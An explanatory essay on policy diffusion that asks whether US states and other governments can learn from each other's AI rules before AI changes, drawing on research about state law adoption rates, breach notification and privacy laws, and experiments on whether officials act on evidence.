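# Can Governments Learn from Each Other's AI Rules Faster than AI Changes?

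## What would it mean for governments to learn from each other's AI rules?

Americans usually trace the idea that governments can learn from one another's laws to U.S. Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis. In a 1932 dissent, he wrote that "a single courageous State may, if its citizens choose, serve as a laboratory", trying new social and economic policies without risk to the rest of the country. Other states can then copy the policies that work. States and countries are now writing different rules for artificial intelligence (AI), from duties to label chatbots as machines to safety requirements for the companies that build the most capable models. Many people hope that governments will likewise notice which AI rules work and copy them.

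The ice case complicates the slogan. In 1925 Oklahoma declared the ice business a public one, like supplying gas or water. Opening an ice plant now required a licence, which a state commission could refuse if existing plants already met the need. When a man named Liebmann started building a plant in Oklahoma City without a licence, the New State Ice Company sued to stop him, and the Court sided with Liebmann. So Brandeis was defending an experiment that his colleagues were shutting down. The experiment was also not very novel, since the commission had already regulated the prices and service of ice plants for 17 years under an older law.

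By 1932, without waiting for a verdict on Oklahoma's law, Arkansas had passed a similar one and legislators had introduced bills in five more states. Meanwhile, American manufacturers, who had made and sold only about 10,000 household refrigerators before 1920, made 75,000 in 1925 alone. Ice sales were still rising when Brandeis wrote, so the Oklahoma law did not look out of date, but the home refrigerator eventually removed most of the need for delivered ice. Even a sound finding about how best to license ice plants would have been useful for only a limited time.

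### Who may run the experiment

American states do not need permission from Congress to regulate business inside their borders. Congress can also legislate on commerce that crosses state lines, which includes most of the AI industry. When it does, it can displace state law on the same matter, which is called preemption, or leave the states free to go further. It can also attach conditions to the money it grants them. Judges can block a state law that conflicts with a valid national one, infringes a constitutional right such as free speech, or burdens trade between states too heavily. The ground on which Oklahoma lost matters less today. According to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *New State Ice Company v. Liebmann (1932)*, the Supreme Court never overruled the decision, but later rulings that recognise broad powers for legislatures have effectively superseded it.

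The laboratory idea is appealing for AI in large part because Congress acts slowly. *Technology Federalism* (Kohler, 2025) describes the states as "regulators of first resort" on new technologies. One of its examples is a 2024 Utah law that requires a chatbot to disclose that it is an AI tool when a user asks. The same law set up a "Learning Laboratory", a supervised programme in which companies can test AI products under temporarily relaxed rules. Such programmes are generally called regulatory sandboxes. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill that same year but said that "a California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

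When nobody knows which rule is best, letting fifty states try different rules also looks safer than committing the whole country to one. DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, call the Brandeis picture the "optimistic view". It is optimistic because it assumes that somebody reads the results of the states' experiments and acts on them.

### Four ways for a rule to travel

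Political scientists call the movement of laws between governments "policy diffusion". *The International Diffusion of Liberalism* (Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett, 2006) defines it as occurring when a country's policy decisions are "systematically conditioned by prior policy choices made in other countries". In other words, one government's adoption of a policy raises or lowers the chance that another adopts it.

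Simmons and her co-authors distinguish four ways policies spread: learning, emulation, competition and coercion. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, apply the same four to antismoking laws in the 675 largest American cities, though they call emulation "imitation". When these researchers write that a city "learns" or "competes", they mean that its mayor, council members and officials do.

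Suppose a state requires any chatbot dealing with the public to announce, at the start of the conversation, that it is a machine. Three years later, five neighbouring states have the same rule. Each mechanism is a different way the rule could have spread.

Perhaps the consumer protection office in the original state published a survey showing that far fewer people now mistook chatbots for human staff, and legislators in a neighboring state read it and voted for the rule. This would be learning, which means adopting, changing or rejecting a policy because of evidence about its results elsewhere. To show that it happened, Simmons and colleagues would look for a link between measured success and later adoption.

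Or perhaps there were no figures, and politicians next door copied the rule because the original state is large and admired, its governor signed the rule in front of cameras, and they wanted to look equally serious about AI. This is emulation, which means copying a policy because of who has it or how normal it looks, without evidence of its results. Shipan and Volden use children to show how emulation differs from learning. A child who sees someone touch a hot burner and keeps away has learned something, while a child who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did is only imitating. Emulation is hard to observe directly, but Gilardi (2016), in *Four Ways We Can Improve Policy Diffusion Research*, suggests watching the political debate for a shift in the burden of proof. At first, supporters must make the case for a policy, but once it looks normal, opponents must make the case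 against it.

Competition could explain the same five adoptions. Governments compete when they adopt or avoid a policy to attract, keep or reassure firms and residents, given what rivals do. Suppose the neighbouring legislatures had always wanted a disclosure rule but feared that chatbot companies would take their business to a state without one. They would have had less to fear once the biggest state in the region had the rule. Competition can stop a policy as well as spread it. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (2024) gives state lotteries as an example of spread, since states without one worried about residents crossing the border to buy tickets. It adds that labour and environmental rules can fail to spread when lawmakers worry that firms will move away. Simmons and colleagues point out that governments come under pressure to match a rival's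 policy even if investors only believe that it improves conditions for business.

In coercion, the bluntest of the four, a more powerful government attaches penalties, money or legal force to the choice. In the invented case, Congress might have threatened to withhold broadband grants from any state without a disclosure rule. The threat of losing highway funds pushed American states to lower speed limits and raise drinking ages in the same way. A more powerful government can also suppress a policy. In Shipan and Volden's antismoking data, a state law that preempted local smoking rules cut the odds of a city adopting one by 94%. Proving coercion means identifying the powerful party, showing that it favoured the policy, and tracing how it applied the pressure.

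The six states could also adopt the same rule without diffusion. If a wave of chatbot fraud hit all of them in the same year, each legislature could write the obvious rule without looking at the others.

### Why spread is not learning

All of these histories can look identical on a map coloured by year of adoption, so a cluster of similar AI laws is not enough to show that governments are learning from each other's experiments.

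*A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion* (Volden, Ting and Carpenter, 2008) made it clearer how bad the problem is. In its mathematical model, governments choose between policies over two periods, knowing each policy's ideological position but not how well it will work. In one version they learn only from their own experience, and in the other they also learn from each other's experiments. The two versions gave similar enough results that Volden, Ting and Carpenter argued much of the accepted evidence of diffusion could have come from governments acting independently.

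Learning is also hard to measure. Gilardi reports a review of more than 100 diffusion studies that counted which indicators researchers had used for each mechanism. Of 47 uses of an indicator to measure learning, only 18 relied on the policy's success. Another ten relied on geographic closeness, which researchers also used 11 times to measure emulation. Shipan and Volden could not easily measure how well smoking rules worked in each city, so they measured the "opportunity to learn", meaning the share of a state's population already living under such a rule. They defend this measure on the grounds that cities rarely repealed the rules and that health research found them effective. That seems reasonable for smoking, but the measure would be a poor guide for a new AI rule, which has no such record.

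The same puzzle appears in AI policy. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compared the public lists that governments keep of their own AI systems. The lists shared a core of descriptive fields, but those set up at around the same time were not noticeably more alike than others, and there was no clear regional clustering. The shared core might come from copying or, equally, from there being only so many ways to describe an AI system. Das and Guha argue that telling which requires evidence of actual relationships among the governments, such as a borrowed template, technical assistance or officials in the same professional network.

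Counting adopters also misses learning that does not end in adoption. Suppose the survey in the invented case had found that people click past the notice and fall for the same tricks as before. Legislators next door who read it and vote the rule down have learned from the experiment, and so has the original state if it repeals or rewrites its law. When no other state adopts a rule, legislators elsewhere may have studied it and rejected it, or they may have ignored it. Volden (2016), in *Failures*, found repeals of this kind among state welfare-to-work policies between 1997 and 2002. When a policy failed in one state, another state with the same policy became much more likely to abandon it.

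Simmons and her co-authors warn that governments can draw the wrong lesson from someone else's experience. They describe research on cuts to public-sector employment in rich countries, where governments responded to evidence that the cuts helped the economy but heavily discounted evidence that larger public sectors helped it. Learning can also shade into emulation, as when a legislature takes its cues from a few familiar neighbours because it cannot study every country. Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons think textbook rational learning requires more information than governments can realistically handle, so this mixture may be the usual case.

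### The learning loop

Emulation can be fast because nobody has to wait for results. Shipan and Volden expected a city that imitates a leader to do so almost immediately, whereas judging whether a policy works "may take months or years". Learning has to go through a sequence of steps, which makes up the learning loop. Its length is a sum of four lags:

*loop = passage to start + start to effect + effect to measurement + measurement to adoption elsewhere*

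Legislatures often delay the start of a law to give companies time to prepare. Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI systems in May 2024 with a planned start in 2026, and California's governor signed an AI transparency law in September 2024 with duties that were also to begin in 2026, according to Kohler. Observers can't see how a law works in practice until it starts, only how companies prepare for it and what they complain about.

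Once a rule starts to apply, companies have to change their products, and then people have to behave differently, before it has an effect. This might take months for a common harm, but it can take much longer for a rare one, because most people would have expected a year without a disaster anyway.

To measure a rule's effect, somebody has to collect data, compare it with data from a place or period without the rule, and publish the answer. If no one recorded how often people mistook chatbots for humans before the law took effect, the comparison may be impossible.

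**Measurement to adoption elsewhere.** This lag is the time officials in another government take to hear about the finding, draft a bill and get it passed. Many state legislatures sit for only part of the year, so a finding published a week after the session closes can wait until the next one. If the finding is evidence against a rule, the lag ends with a vote to reject or repeal the rule.

Adding the lags is a simplification, since some of the work can overlap (a careful state would start measuring before its law took effect). But it shows why speeding up one step may achieve little if another is long.

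The loop has to be compared with the usable life of a lesson, which is how long a finding about a rule stays true enough to guide a decision while AI changes. A finding can expire without becoming false if it comes to describe a product that few people use any more, like the delivered ice in Oklahoma. Some findings will last longer than others. Whether people read warning notices depends partly on people, who change slowly, but the best wording for one type of chatbot may not outlast that type of chatbot.

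A lesson helps only if the loop is shorter than the lesson's usable life, counting both from the day the original rule passes. Counting from that day slightly understates how long a lesson stays useful, because evidence gathered in the second year describes the AI of that year. It fits best when the rule itself is written around the AI that existed when it passed.

Put some made-up numbers on the disclosure rule:

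| Step | Months | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Passage to start | 12 | 12 |
| Start to effect | 6 | 18 |
| Effect to measurement | 9 | 27 |
| Measurement to adoption elsewhere | 9 | 36 |

Suppose that 30 months after the rule passes, most people have stopped typing to chatbots and instead send AI agents to deal with companies for them. A notice at the top of a chat window no longer reaches them. The survey was accurate when it came out in month 27, but the neighbouring legislature acts on it in month 36, six months after it stopped being useful.

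If the original state had given companies three months to prepare instead of 12, the loop would shrink to 27 months and narrowly pass the test. But if the neighbour also gave companies three months to prepare, its law would take effect in month 30, as the lesson runs out. To do much good, a lesson has to last well beyond the end of the loop.

A state that simply copied the text could have had the same law in month four, eight months before the original took effect, so the copy could not have reflected how the original worked. It takes 36 months to learn that. Copying might still be sensible if the harm is serious and the notice costs companies almost nothing.

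## How fast do laws usually spread between US states?

American states usually take years to adopt each other's laws, and many never do. The state in the invented case, which copied its neighbour's chatbot rule within four months, would be far quicker than normal. Political scientists have timed the spread of state laws since the 1960s. Their figures provide a baseline for judging whether AI laws are spreading unusually fast, but they don't measure whether states learn from each other.

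### From 88 programmes to 728

Walker (1969), in *The Diffusion of Innovations among the American States*, collected adoption dates for 88 state programmes, from compulsory schooling to gasoline taxes, each enacted by at least 20 state legislatures before 1965. To score each state's speed, he calculated what fraction of the time between a programme's first and last adoption had passed before the state acted. He averaged these fractions across programmes and subtracted the result from 1, so faster states scored higher. New York scored highest, at 0.656, and Mississippi lowest, at 0.298, although Mississippi was the first state to adopt a general sales tax.

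Walker also found that programmes begun in 1870–1899 took an average of 52 years to reach their last adopter, compared with 26 years for those begun in 1930–1966. He pointed out that part of this fall arose because the newer programmes had had less time to spread to late adopters. The time to reach the first 20 states is a fairer comparison, and it fell only from 22.9 years to 18.4.

That gain is small given how much easier it had become to hear about other states' programmes. State officials had five national professional associations before 1900 and at least 86 by 1966, which spread ideas through conferences and newsletters. Walker thought these contacts, along with federal grants, had mostly helped the slow states catch up, while the pioneers moved at about the same pace as before.

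He did not assume that states had studied the laws they copied. After California passed a "fair trade" law in 1931, 20 states adopted it word for word or with minor changes, and 10 of them copied two serious typographical errors.

Walker's score treats a state that had not adopted a programme by the time he stopped counting as though it had adopted at the very end. Boehmke and Skinner (2012) rebuilt the score using event history analysis, which deals better with states that haven't adopted. Each year, the researcher looks only at the states that don't yet have the law and calculates what share of them adopt it. That share estimates the adoption hazard, the chance that a government without a policy adopts it in a given year. A state that never adopts the law is counted every year as still being without it.

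*SPID* (Boehmke, Brockway, Desmarais and colleagues, 2020) expanded the data, bringing together 728 policies in the State Policy Innovation and Diffusion database. NetworkInference's *policies*, the documentation for a software package that includes an early version of the database, gives an average of 24 adopting states per policy. So even the policies that made it into the database had, on average, reached just under half the states, though some may still have been spreading.

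### A 5% chance each year

DellaVigna and Kim took 549 policies from that database and added 53 that economists had studied in working papers. The resulting 602 laws run from the 1950s to 2020 and cover 20 subjects, including education, abortion, guns and taxes. The data exclude Alaska and Hawaii because their records are patchy.

For every law, in every year, they modelled the choice facing each state that had not yet adopted it:

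*log-odds of adopting this year = baseline for that law + traits of the state + sum of (weight × adoption by similar states)*

Log-odds are a way of writing a probability so that the different influences on it can be added up. The average yearly chance of adoption in the data was about 3% in each period up to the 1980s and about 5% in each decade from the 1990s.

These look like tiny numbers, but they compound. If the chance in each year is *h*, the share of states with the law after *t* years is:

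*share = 1 − (1 − h)^t*

With *h* at 0.05, about 40% of states have the law after ten years (1 − 0.95^10), and half have it after about 13.5 years. With *h* at 0.03, only 26% have it after ten years, and reaching half takes about 23 years. These waiting times are rough because DellaVigna and Kim report the chances to two decimal places. A reported 0.05 could be anywhere from 0.045 to 0.055, which would put the halfway point between 12 and 15 years.

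The formula assumes the chance of adoption is the same every year and for every state, which is plainly wrong for any particular law but works quite well as an average. At 3% a year, 20 of the 48 contiguous states would adopt a law in just under 18 years, close to the 18.4 years that Walker measured for 1930–1966. Some of that agreement is probably luck, since the laws in the two samples were chosen in different ways.

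Both samples also overstate how quickly laws spread between states. DellaVigna and Kim excluded from this model any law that fewer than five states adopted, which raises the average. They also stopped counting each law in the year of its last adoption in their data. Suppose one state a year adopts a law for ten years, and no state adopts it after that. Those ten years contain 10 adoptions out of 435 yearly chances, a hazard of 2.3%. Counting another ten years, in which the other 38 states never adopt it, would make it 10 out of 815, or 1.2%. A forecast of 5% a year is therefore optimistic for a newly passed law that might not spread.

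The speed-up was also uneven. More laws now reach a dozen or so states quickly, but there is no good evidence that more of them reach a majority. Of the laws that first appeared in the 1980s and 1990s, 54% had ten or fewer adopters by their tenth year, compared with 33% of laws that appeared after 2000. The share with 11 to 20 adopters rose from 22% to 37%. The share with more than 20 rose from 25% to 30%, but DellaVigna and Kim had only 46 recent laws to work with, so a difference that small could easily be chance.

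### Who follows whom

One possible explanation for that pattern is that states increasingly follow other states run by the same party, and neither party runs enough states for a law to spread nationwide this way.

DellaVigna and Kim measured similarity between states in four ways. For geography, they took the 15 states closest to the one making the decision. For demographics and the economy, they took the third of states most similar to it in population, income, urbanisation, and employment in farming and manufacturing. For voting, they took the third of states with the most similar Republican share of the presidential vote. For party control, they grouped states by whether Democrats held the governorship and both legislative chambers, Republicans held all three, or control was split.

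They then asked whether the similar states had adopted a law more often than chance would predict. Say 16 states have a law. If five of them are among a state's 15 nearest neighbours, that is about what random spread would produce, and the score is 0.01. If ten of them are, the score is 0.998, almost the maximum of 1. A score near −1 means that the neighbours have conspicuously stayed away. Because all four measures use the same scale, their weights in the model can be compared directly:

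| Similarity in | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Demographics and economy | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Presidential vote | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Party control | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.64 |

DellaVigna and Kim describe geography as the best predictor of how laws spread up to the 1990s. That is fair for the period as a whole, though it doesn't fit the 1980s well. Geography is still as strong a predictor as it was then, but party politics has become a stronger one.

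With a weight of 0.64, a state under one-party control that has a 5% chance of adopting a law this year would have about a 9% chance if the score for party control rose from 0 to 1 and nothing else changed. If the score fell to −1 instead, the chance would drop below 3%. If these chances stayed constant from year to year, the halfway point would come after about seven years in the first case and 25 years in the second. For states with divided government, adoption by other divided states did not help predict whether they would adopt a law.

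The older pattern fits Walker's account. He thought that officials compare their state with a "league" of familiar ones, usually nearby. For example, the officers of Missouri's teachers' association knew that neighbouring Illinois gave its schools more money, but they preferred to point out how well Missouri did next to Arkansas, Oklahoma and Nebraska. Walker also found that bigger, richer states adopted programmes sooner, but DellaVigna and Kim found no reliable sign that population or income made a state quicker.

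To test whether the party effect only reflects voters in similar states wanting similar things, DellaVigna and Kim added survey measures of voters' opinions, and migration between states as a stand-in for the flow of information. For 2000–2020, the weight on presidential vote fell from 0.41 to 0.29, so voters' views explain some of that effect. The weight on party control barely moved, from 0.58 to 0.55. DellaVigna and Kim also found that when one party took full control of a state between 1990 and 2020, the yearly chance of passing laws that leaned its way rose by about two percentage points relative to laws that leaned the other way. Laws with no partisan lean became no more likely to pass, and takeovers before 1990 had no such effect.

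This is better evidence than the rest of the model, which only describes who adopts after whom. The rest of the model cannot distinguish learning from emulation or the influence of a shared lobbyist, and DellaVigna and Kim do not claim that it can. They found partisanship in the spread of both effective and ineffective policies.

Federal money once overrode these patterns. In 1966, the federal government began subsidising Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. 26 states joined in the first year and nearly all within four, in no partisan order. The federal government offered even better terms to expand Medicaid in 2014, paying the full cost for newly eligible people at first and 90% later. But adoption followed party lines, even though the Republican states that held out had more people who stood to benefit.

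The change matters a good deal for any law that starts in California. When DellaVigna and Kim simulated the spread of such a law with the weights of the 1990s, it spread mainly through the West, with some early adopters in the Northeast and Florida. With the weights of the 2010s, it spread to Oregon, Washington and the Northeast, and became less likely to reach Utah or Arizona.

### Two digital laws that started in California

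The 602 laws included in the averages spread at widely varying speeds. Two of the closest precedents for AI rules began in California, but one spread much faster than the other.

Breach notification laws require organisations to tell people when someone has stolen or exposed their personal data. California passed its law in 2002, and it took effect in 2003. In 2005, the data broker ChoicePoint disclosed a breach affecting 163,000 consumers. According to Roll Call's *What's a Data Breach?* (2015), 22 states enacted notification laws that year. That is 45% of the states other than California, about nine times the normal yearly rate. Bingisser found that most of the state laws followed California's model.

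By the end of 2009, 45 states had a breach notification law. The last five took as long as the first 45. In 2008, the blog post *Iowa breach law arrives a bit early* fitted a curve that matched the earlier adoption dates almost perfectly, and playfully predicted that the final state would act on October 9, 2011. But the last state, Alabama, didn't pass its law until 2018, as Dempsey notes in *IAPP updates its US state breach notice resource*.

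California's second export was the comprehensive privacy law, which gives people rights to see, correct and delete the data that companies hold on them. Fazlioglu (2025), in *US State Comprehensive Privacy Laws Report 2025*, lists the adoptions by year. After California in 2018, nobody followed until Virginia and Colorado in 2021. Utah and Connecticut came next in 2022, then seven states in 2023 and another seven in 2024. In 2025 there were none. Oklahoma, Alabama, Louisiana and Vermont joined in the first half of 2026, as Venable's *2026 Mid-Year State Privacy Law Update* (2026) reports, which makes 23. (Some counts give 24, because they include a Florida law that applies only to companies with more than $1 billion in revenue.)

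Here are both laws beside the pace that a constant 5% chance would produce, counting California as the first state each time:

| Years after California's law | States at a 5% hazard | Breach notification | Comprehensive privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | at least 23 | 3 |
| 7 | 16 | 45 | 19 |
| 16 | 28 | 50 | not yet known |

Privacy laws spread slowly at first and are now somewhat ahead of the average. Their hazard averaged about 7% a year over the eight years, but no single year was close to that. It was zero in three of them and 18% in 2024, when seven of the 38 remaining states passed one. Projections of the trend from 2020 or from 2024 would have been badly wrong.

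These laws also haven't followed the party pattern closely. The adopters in 2023 included Texas and Tennessee as well as Oregon and Delaware, and DLA Piper (2026) reports that Alabama's bill passed the House 104 to 0 and the Senate 34 to 0. A pattern averaged across hundreds of laws may not hold for any one subject. In DellaVigna and Kim's example from public health, vaccination rules since 1980 had spread without regard to party, but COVID rules spread along party lines.

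Counts of first adoptions also leave out later amendments. In 2025, no state adopted a new privacy law, but eight states amended their existing ones.

### Simple, prominent laws spread faster

Walker's preliminary comparison found little difference in how programmes on different subjects spread. Later researchers found that other features of a policy matter a lot. Laws with broad appeal and simple content spread faster than complicated, costly regulation. Adoptions of these faster-spreading laws tend to follow a steep S-shaped curve, in which a few states adopt early, many follow in quick succession, and the remaining adoptions come slowly. In *Policy Diffusion Dynamics in America*, Boushey examined more than 130 policies and found that a significant minority spread in "outbreaks" of extremely rapid adoption across the states.

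Simple rules spread faster because legislators can explain them in a sentence, adapt another state's text without much expert help, and vote for them while the public still cares. A complicated rule gives opponents more to object to and committees more to negotiate, so the scandal that made the issue urgent may be forgotten by the time they finish.

Breach notification had the advantages of simplicity and publicity. Its core rule is that a company must tell you if it loses your data, and the ChoicePoint breach put the problem in the news. A comprehensive privacy law has to settle which companies it covers, which data count as sensitive, what people may demand and who enforces the law. Since breach notification was both simpler and better publicized, we can't separate the two effects from these two cases, but the cases fit the wider research.

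Boushey argues that the picture of states as laboratories, evaluating each other's policies, cannot account for the outbreaks. Breach notification laws show why. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had yet measured whether the laws reduced identity theft. They compared identity theft complaints in states with and without a law, because a disclosure law brings more breaches to light and a simple count of breaches would make the problem look worse. An early version, using data up to 2007, found a fall of only about 2%, as Schneier (2009) reported in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*. With data up to 2009, the estimate was a 5.7% fall in identity theft caused by breaches.

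Around 40 states had passed a law before even the early estimate existed. The 22 that acted in 2005 had California's text to work from and a scandal to respond to, but no one had yet measured whether the law reduced identity theft.

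## Do governments copy the policies that work?

Results can't explain the early spread of breach notification laws, because nobody had yet measured the laws' effects. To find out whether results ever matter, researchers need a policy whose effects became visible while other governments were still deciding whether to adopt it. Only a handful of studies come close. They suggest that governments sometimes copy what works, but that party and habit often matter more.

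### Health insurance for children

The Children's Health Insurance Program is one of the closest examples in American policy of Brandeis's idea of states as laboratories. Congress created it in 1997 to help states insure children whose families earn too much to qualify for Medicaid. States could design their own versions, so within a few years the country had dozens of variations with the same aim.

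Volden (2006), in *States as Policy Laboratories*, studied how US states changed their children's health insurance programmes between 1998 and 2001. He paired each state with every other state and checked each year whether the first had made its programme more like the second's. He counted a programme as successful if fewer of the state's poor children lacked insurance. States were more likely to move towards a successful programme than towards a failing one. They also tended to follow states with similar politics, populations and budgets, whether or not those states were nearby.

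Gilardi and Fueglister (2008) discuss a possible "emulation bias" in this method. If a state hasn't yet changed its programme, no other state can copy the change from it, so every pair in which it is the state that might be copied counts as a case of not copying. If the states that changed early also happened to have better results, for whatever reason, the data would appear to show states copying success even if no official had ever looked at another state's results.

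### Learning what voters will tolerate

*Who Learns from What in Policy Diffusion Processes?* (Gilardi 2010) avoids this problem by dropping the pairs in which copying was impossible. It studies cuts to unemployment benefits in 18 rich countries. It counts a possible case of copying whenever one government cut the share of lost pay that benefits replace after another government had done so during its own last completed term.

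He then looked at whether unemployment had fallen during the term of the government that cut first, and whether the leader's party had gained votes at the next election. Across all governments, neither made a clear difference, which on its own would suggest that none of them were learning.

But left-wing and right-wing governments responded to different things. A government made up entirely of left-wing parties was about 7 percentage points more likely to copy a cut if unemployment had fallen in the other country than if it had risen. Entirely right-wing governments showed no visible response to unemployment, but were about 4 percentage points more likely to copy a cut if the party behind it had gained votes than if it had lost them.

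Gilardi's explanation is that right-wing parties already thought lower benefits would reduce unemployment, but didn't know whether they could cut benefits and stay in office, since voters dislike such cuts. In a 1996 survey covering 13 of these countries, only 22.5% of people on average wanted their government to spend less on unemployment benefits. Left-wing parties doubted cuts would work, so good results abroad could still change their minds.

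Some simple arithmetic shows why the same evidence can move one politician and leave another where they were. Say that three legislators are considering a rule, and each will vote for it if they think it more likely than not to work. A study comes out in its favour, and such a study is four times as likely to appear if the rule works as if it doesn't:

| Legislator | Belief before the study | Belief after the study | Vote |
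|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 10% | 31% | Still no |
| Undecided | 50% | 80% | Changes to yes |
| Supporter | 90% | 97% | Still yes |

All three updated their beliefs correctly, but the study changed only one vote. In a legislature full of sceptics and supporters, it would have changed almost no votes.

Gilardi's result has two caveats. Unemployment changes for many reasons, so a government that copied a cut after unemployment fell elsewhere may have drawn a conclusion the evidence didn't support. Also, when Gilardi counted only larger cuts, of more than 0.75 percentage points, he could no longer reliably detect the difference in how left and right responded to unemployment, although the difference in their responses to votes remained.

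The distinction matters for AI because the two kinds of lessons become available at different times. Legislators can see within one election cycle whether a governor who signed an AI law lost votes because of it. That is useful to a politician, but it is very weak evidence of whether the law protected anyone.

### Giving research to Brazilian mayors

Both of these studies infer learning from patterns in what governments did. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) tested learning directly by giving research findings to some Brazilian mayors but not others.

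Hjort and colleagues first asked 764 local officials, most of them mayors, to estimate how much a programme for young children would raise test scores. The officials could then buy the result of a real trial with tickets for a lottery whose prize was a trip to the United States. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36, and they were willing to pay more for trials with more participants. After seeing a result, the average official moved their estimate towards it. About a quarter did not change their estimates, but the researchers found no general tendency to accept welcome results and dismiss unwelcome ones.

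The second experiment, held around a convention for 1,818 newly elected and re-elected mayors, measured what mayors did with research on letters reminding people to pay their taxes. In one Peruvian trial, simple reminders had raised the number of people paying by 10%, and reminders adding that most people pay on time had raised it by 20%. Hjort and colleagues invited 881 of the mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session about this research, and 37.9% of those invited came.

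When interviewers phoned the town halls 15 to 24 months later, about 32% of towns in the uninvited group were sending reminders. Attending the session raised the chance of sending them by an estimated 10.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 20 points. Averaged over all invited mayors, most of whom did not attend, the gain was about 4 points.

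Because a lottery decided who got the invitation, this is much stronger evidence of cause than a pattern in adoption dates. It is less clear why the invitation led to the change. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a plain recommendation to send reminder letters, with no research behind it, might have worked as well. The attending mayors and their tax officials did have more accurate beliefs about the letters' effect, which at least fits the idea that the findings mattered.

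Tax reminders are also easy to adopt, because they cost little, bring in money and have no organised opponents. A mayor could plausibly start mailing them within a month of hearing about them, while most laws take longer to put in place.

### Cities that ignored their own trials

If evidence persuades politicians, it should do so most easily when it comes from their own city and their own staff helped produce it. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up 73 randomised trials of "nudges", such as a clearer letter about an unpaid fine. Thirty American cities had run the trials between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies psychology to public services. On average, the nudges raised the share of people who did what the city wanted by 1.9 percentage points, from a base of about 15%.

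The city departments had helped design the letters and cleared the legal and political obstacles before the trials began. Afterwards they received a short, readable report. Years later, staff said they remembered the result in 15 cases, and they were right in 14 of them.

Even so, the cities went on to use a nudge after only 27% of the trials. More surprisingly, it hardly mattered whether the nudge had worked:

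| Result of the trial | Share of nudges adopted |
|---|---|
| Negative estimate | 25% |
| Positive estimate, but possibly due to chance | 25% |
| Positive and statistically significant | 30% |

Cities adopted more of the nudges with large effects (38% of the top third, compared with 17% of the bottom third), but with so few trials, that gap could also be due to chance.

Cities were much more likely to keep a nudge if they had already been sending that kind of letter before the trial. They kept it 67% of the time when the trial only changed the wording of an existing letter, and 12% of the time when it introduced a new one. Researchers and people who run such trials had expected a gap of 11 percentage points, but the actual gap was 55.

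DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this to inertia. When a letter already exists, somebody has the job of sending it, and new wording goes out with the next batch. When the letter was created for a trial, nobody sends it again unless a manager makes it a priority. Cities that didn't adopt a new letter had usually stopped writing to people rather than chosen a different version. The pattern was similar for online messages, so printing costs don't explain it.

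As a result, cities got about a third of the benefit they would have had from adopting every effective nudge. This is a reason to doubt that lawmakers in one state will act on an evaluation from another, because these cities had far fewer reasons not to act. Legislatures may have a similar bias towards amending existing laws, but DellaVigna and colleagues did not study legislatures.

### When the experiment flatters the policy

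Governments can also draw the wrong lessons from results they take seriously. China's central government has long tested policies in selected places before rolling them out nationally, and no other country has done this on the same scale. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2025) covers these experiments since 1980.

More than 80% of the experiments Wang and Yang studied took place in areas that were economically better off than a representative sample, and much of this bias came from conflicting incentives at different levels of government. Local politicians also put in extra money and effort during the experiments, since a success could help their careers, but that effort stopped when the policy went national. The central government did not fully allow for either problem when it judged the results, and experiments in favourable places were substantially more likely to become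 national policy.

Suppose, for example, that a training scheme raises wages by 2% in an ordinary county but by 6% in a rich county with an ambitious mayor and twice the staff. A government that reads an accurate report from the rich county may expect 6% everywhere and get 2%.

American states choose whether to experiment, so the first to try a rule are unlikely to be typical. A state with experienced technology regulators might get good results from an AI law that would achieve little in a state with no one to enforce it.

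### Party and the willingness to look

The Brazilian officials were willing to pay for research on a subject that did not divide them much. *Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion* (Butler, Volden, Dynes and Shor, 2017) reports survey experiments with American municipal officials on two more contentious subjects, zoning and home foreclosures. The officials read descriptions of other cities' policies and could choose to find out more. Those whose ideology inclined them against a policy were less willing to do so, and some declined, whereas the sceptic in the table above did read the study.

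DellaVigna and Kim, whose model of 602 state laws supplied the usual rates of adoption, also checked whether party politics affects good policies less than bad ones. For the laws that economists had evaluated, they separated those with beneficial effects from those with harmful, mixed or no effects. They then estimated how strongly adoption by states under the same party's control predicted that another state would adopt:

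| Weight on party control | 1980s–1990s | 2000s–2010s |
|---|---|---|
| Effective policies | −0.15 | 0.59 |
| Ineffective policies | −0.12 | 0.62 |

The two earlier figures are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The later ones are large and nearly identical. If good results helped a policy spread across party lines, the weight for effective policies should have been lower.

This comparison includes fewer than 20 policies in each group, so it could miss a modest difference. It also can't prove that legislators ignored the evidence, because they may not have had any. The economists' papers came out between 2012 and 2021, and states had passed many of the laws years earlier. DellaVigna and Kim also didn't test whether effective policies spread faster or further than ineffective ones.

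### Governments that only look as if they are learning

Even if researchers found a successful policy spreading and a failed one disappearing, that wouldn't prove that governments copy policies that work. Volden and colleagues argued from their model that governments acting independently can produce much the same pattern.

In a hypothetical example, twenty states want to reduce chatbot fraud. Ten pick rule A and ten pick rule B, and none of them pays attention to the others. Rule A works in 80% of the states that try it, and rule B in 30%. After two years, each state checks its own fraud figures. It keeps its rule if the rule worked and switches to the other if it didn't.

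Eight of the ten states with rule A keep it, and seven of the ten with rule B switch to A, so the number of states with rule A rises from ten to 15. Each state learns only from its own experience, but a researcher with a list of adoption dates would see seven states drop a rule that mostly fails and adopt one that mostly works, after other states had used it successfully. This is exactly the pattern that learning from others would produce.

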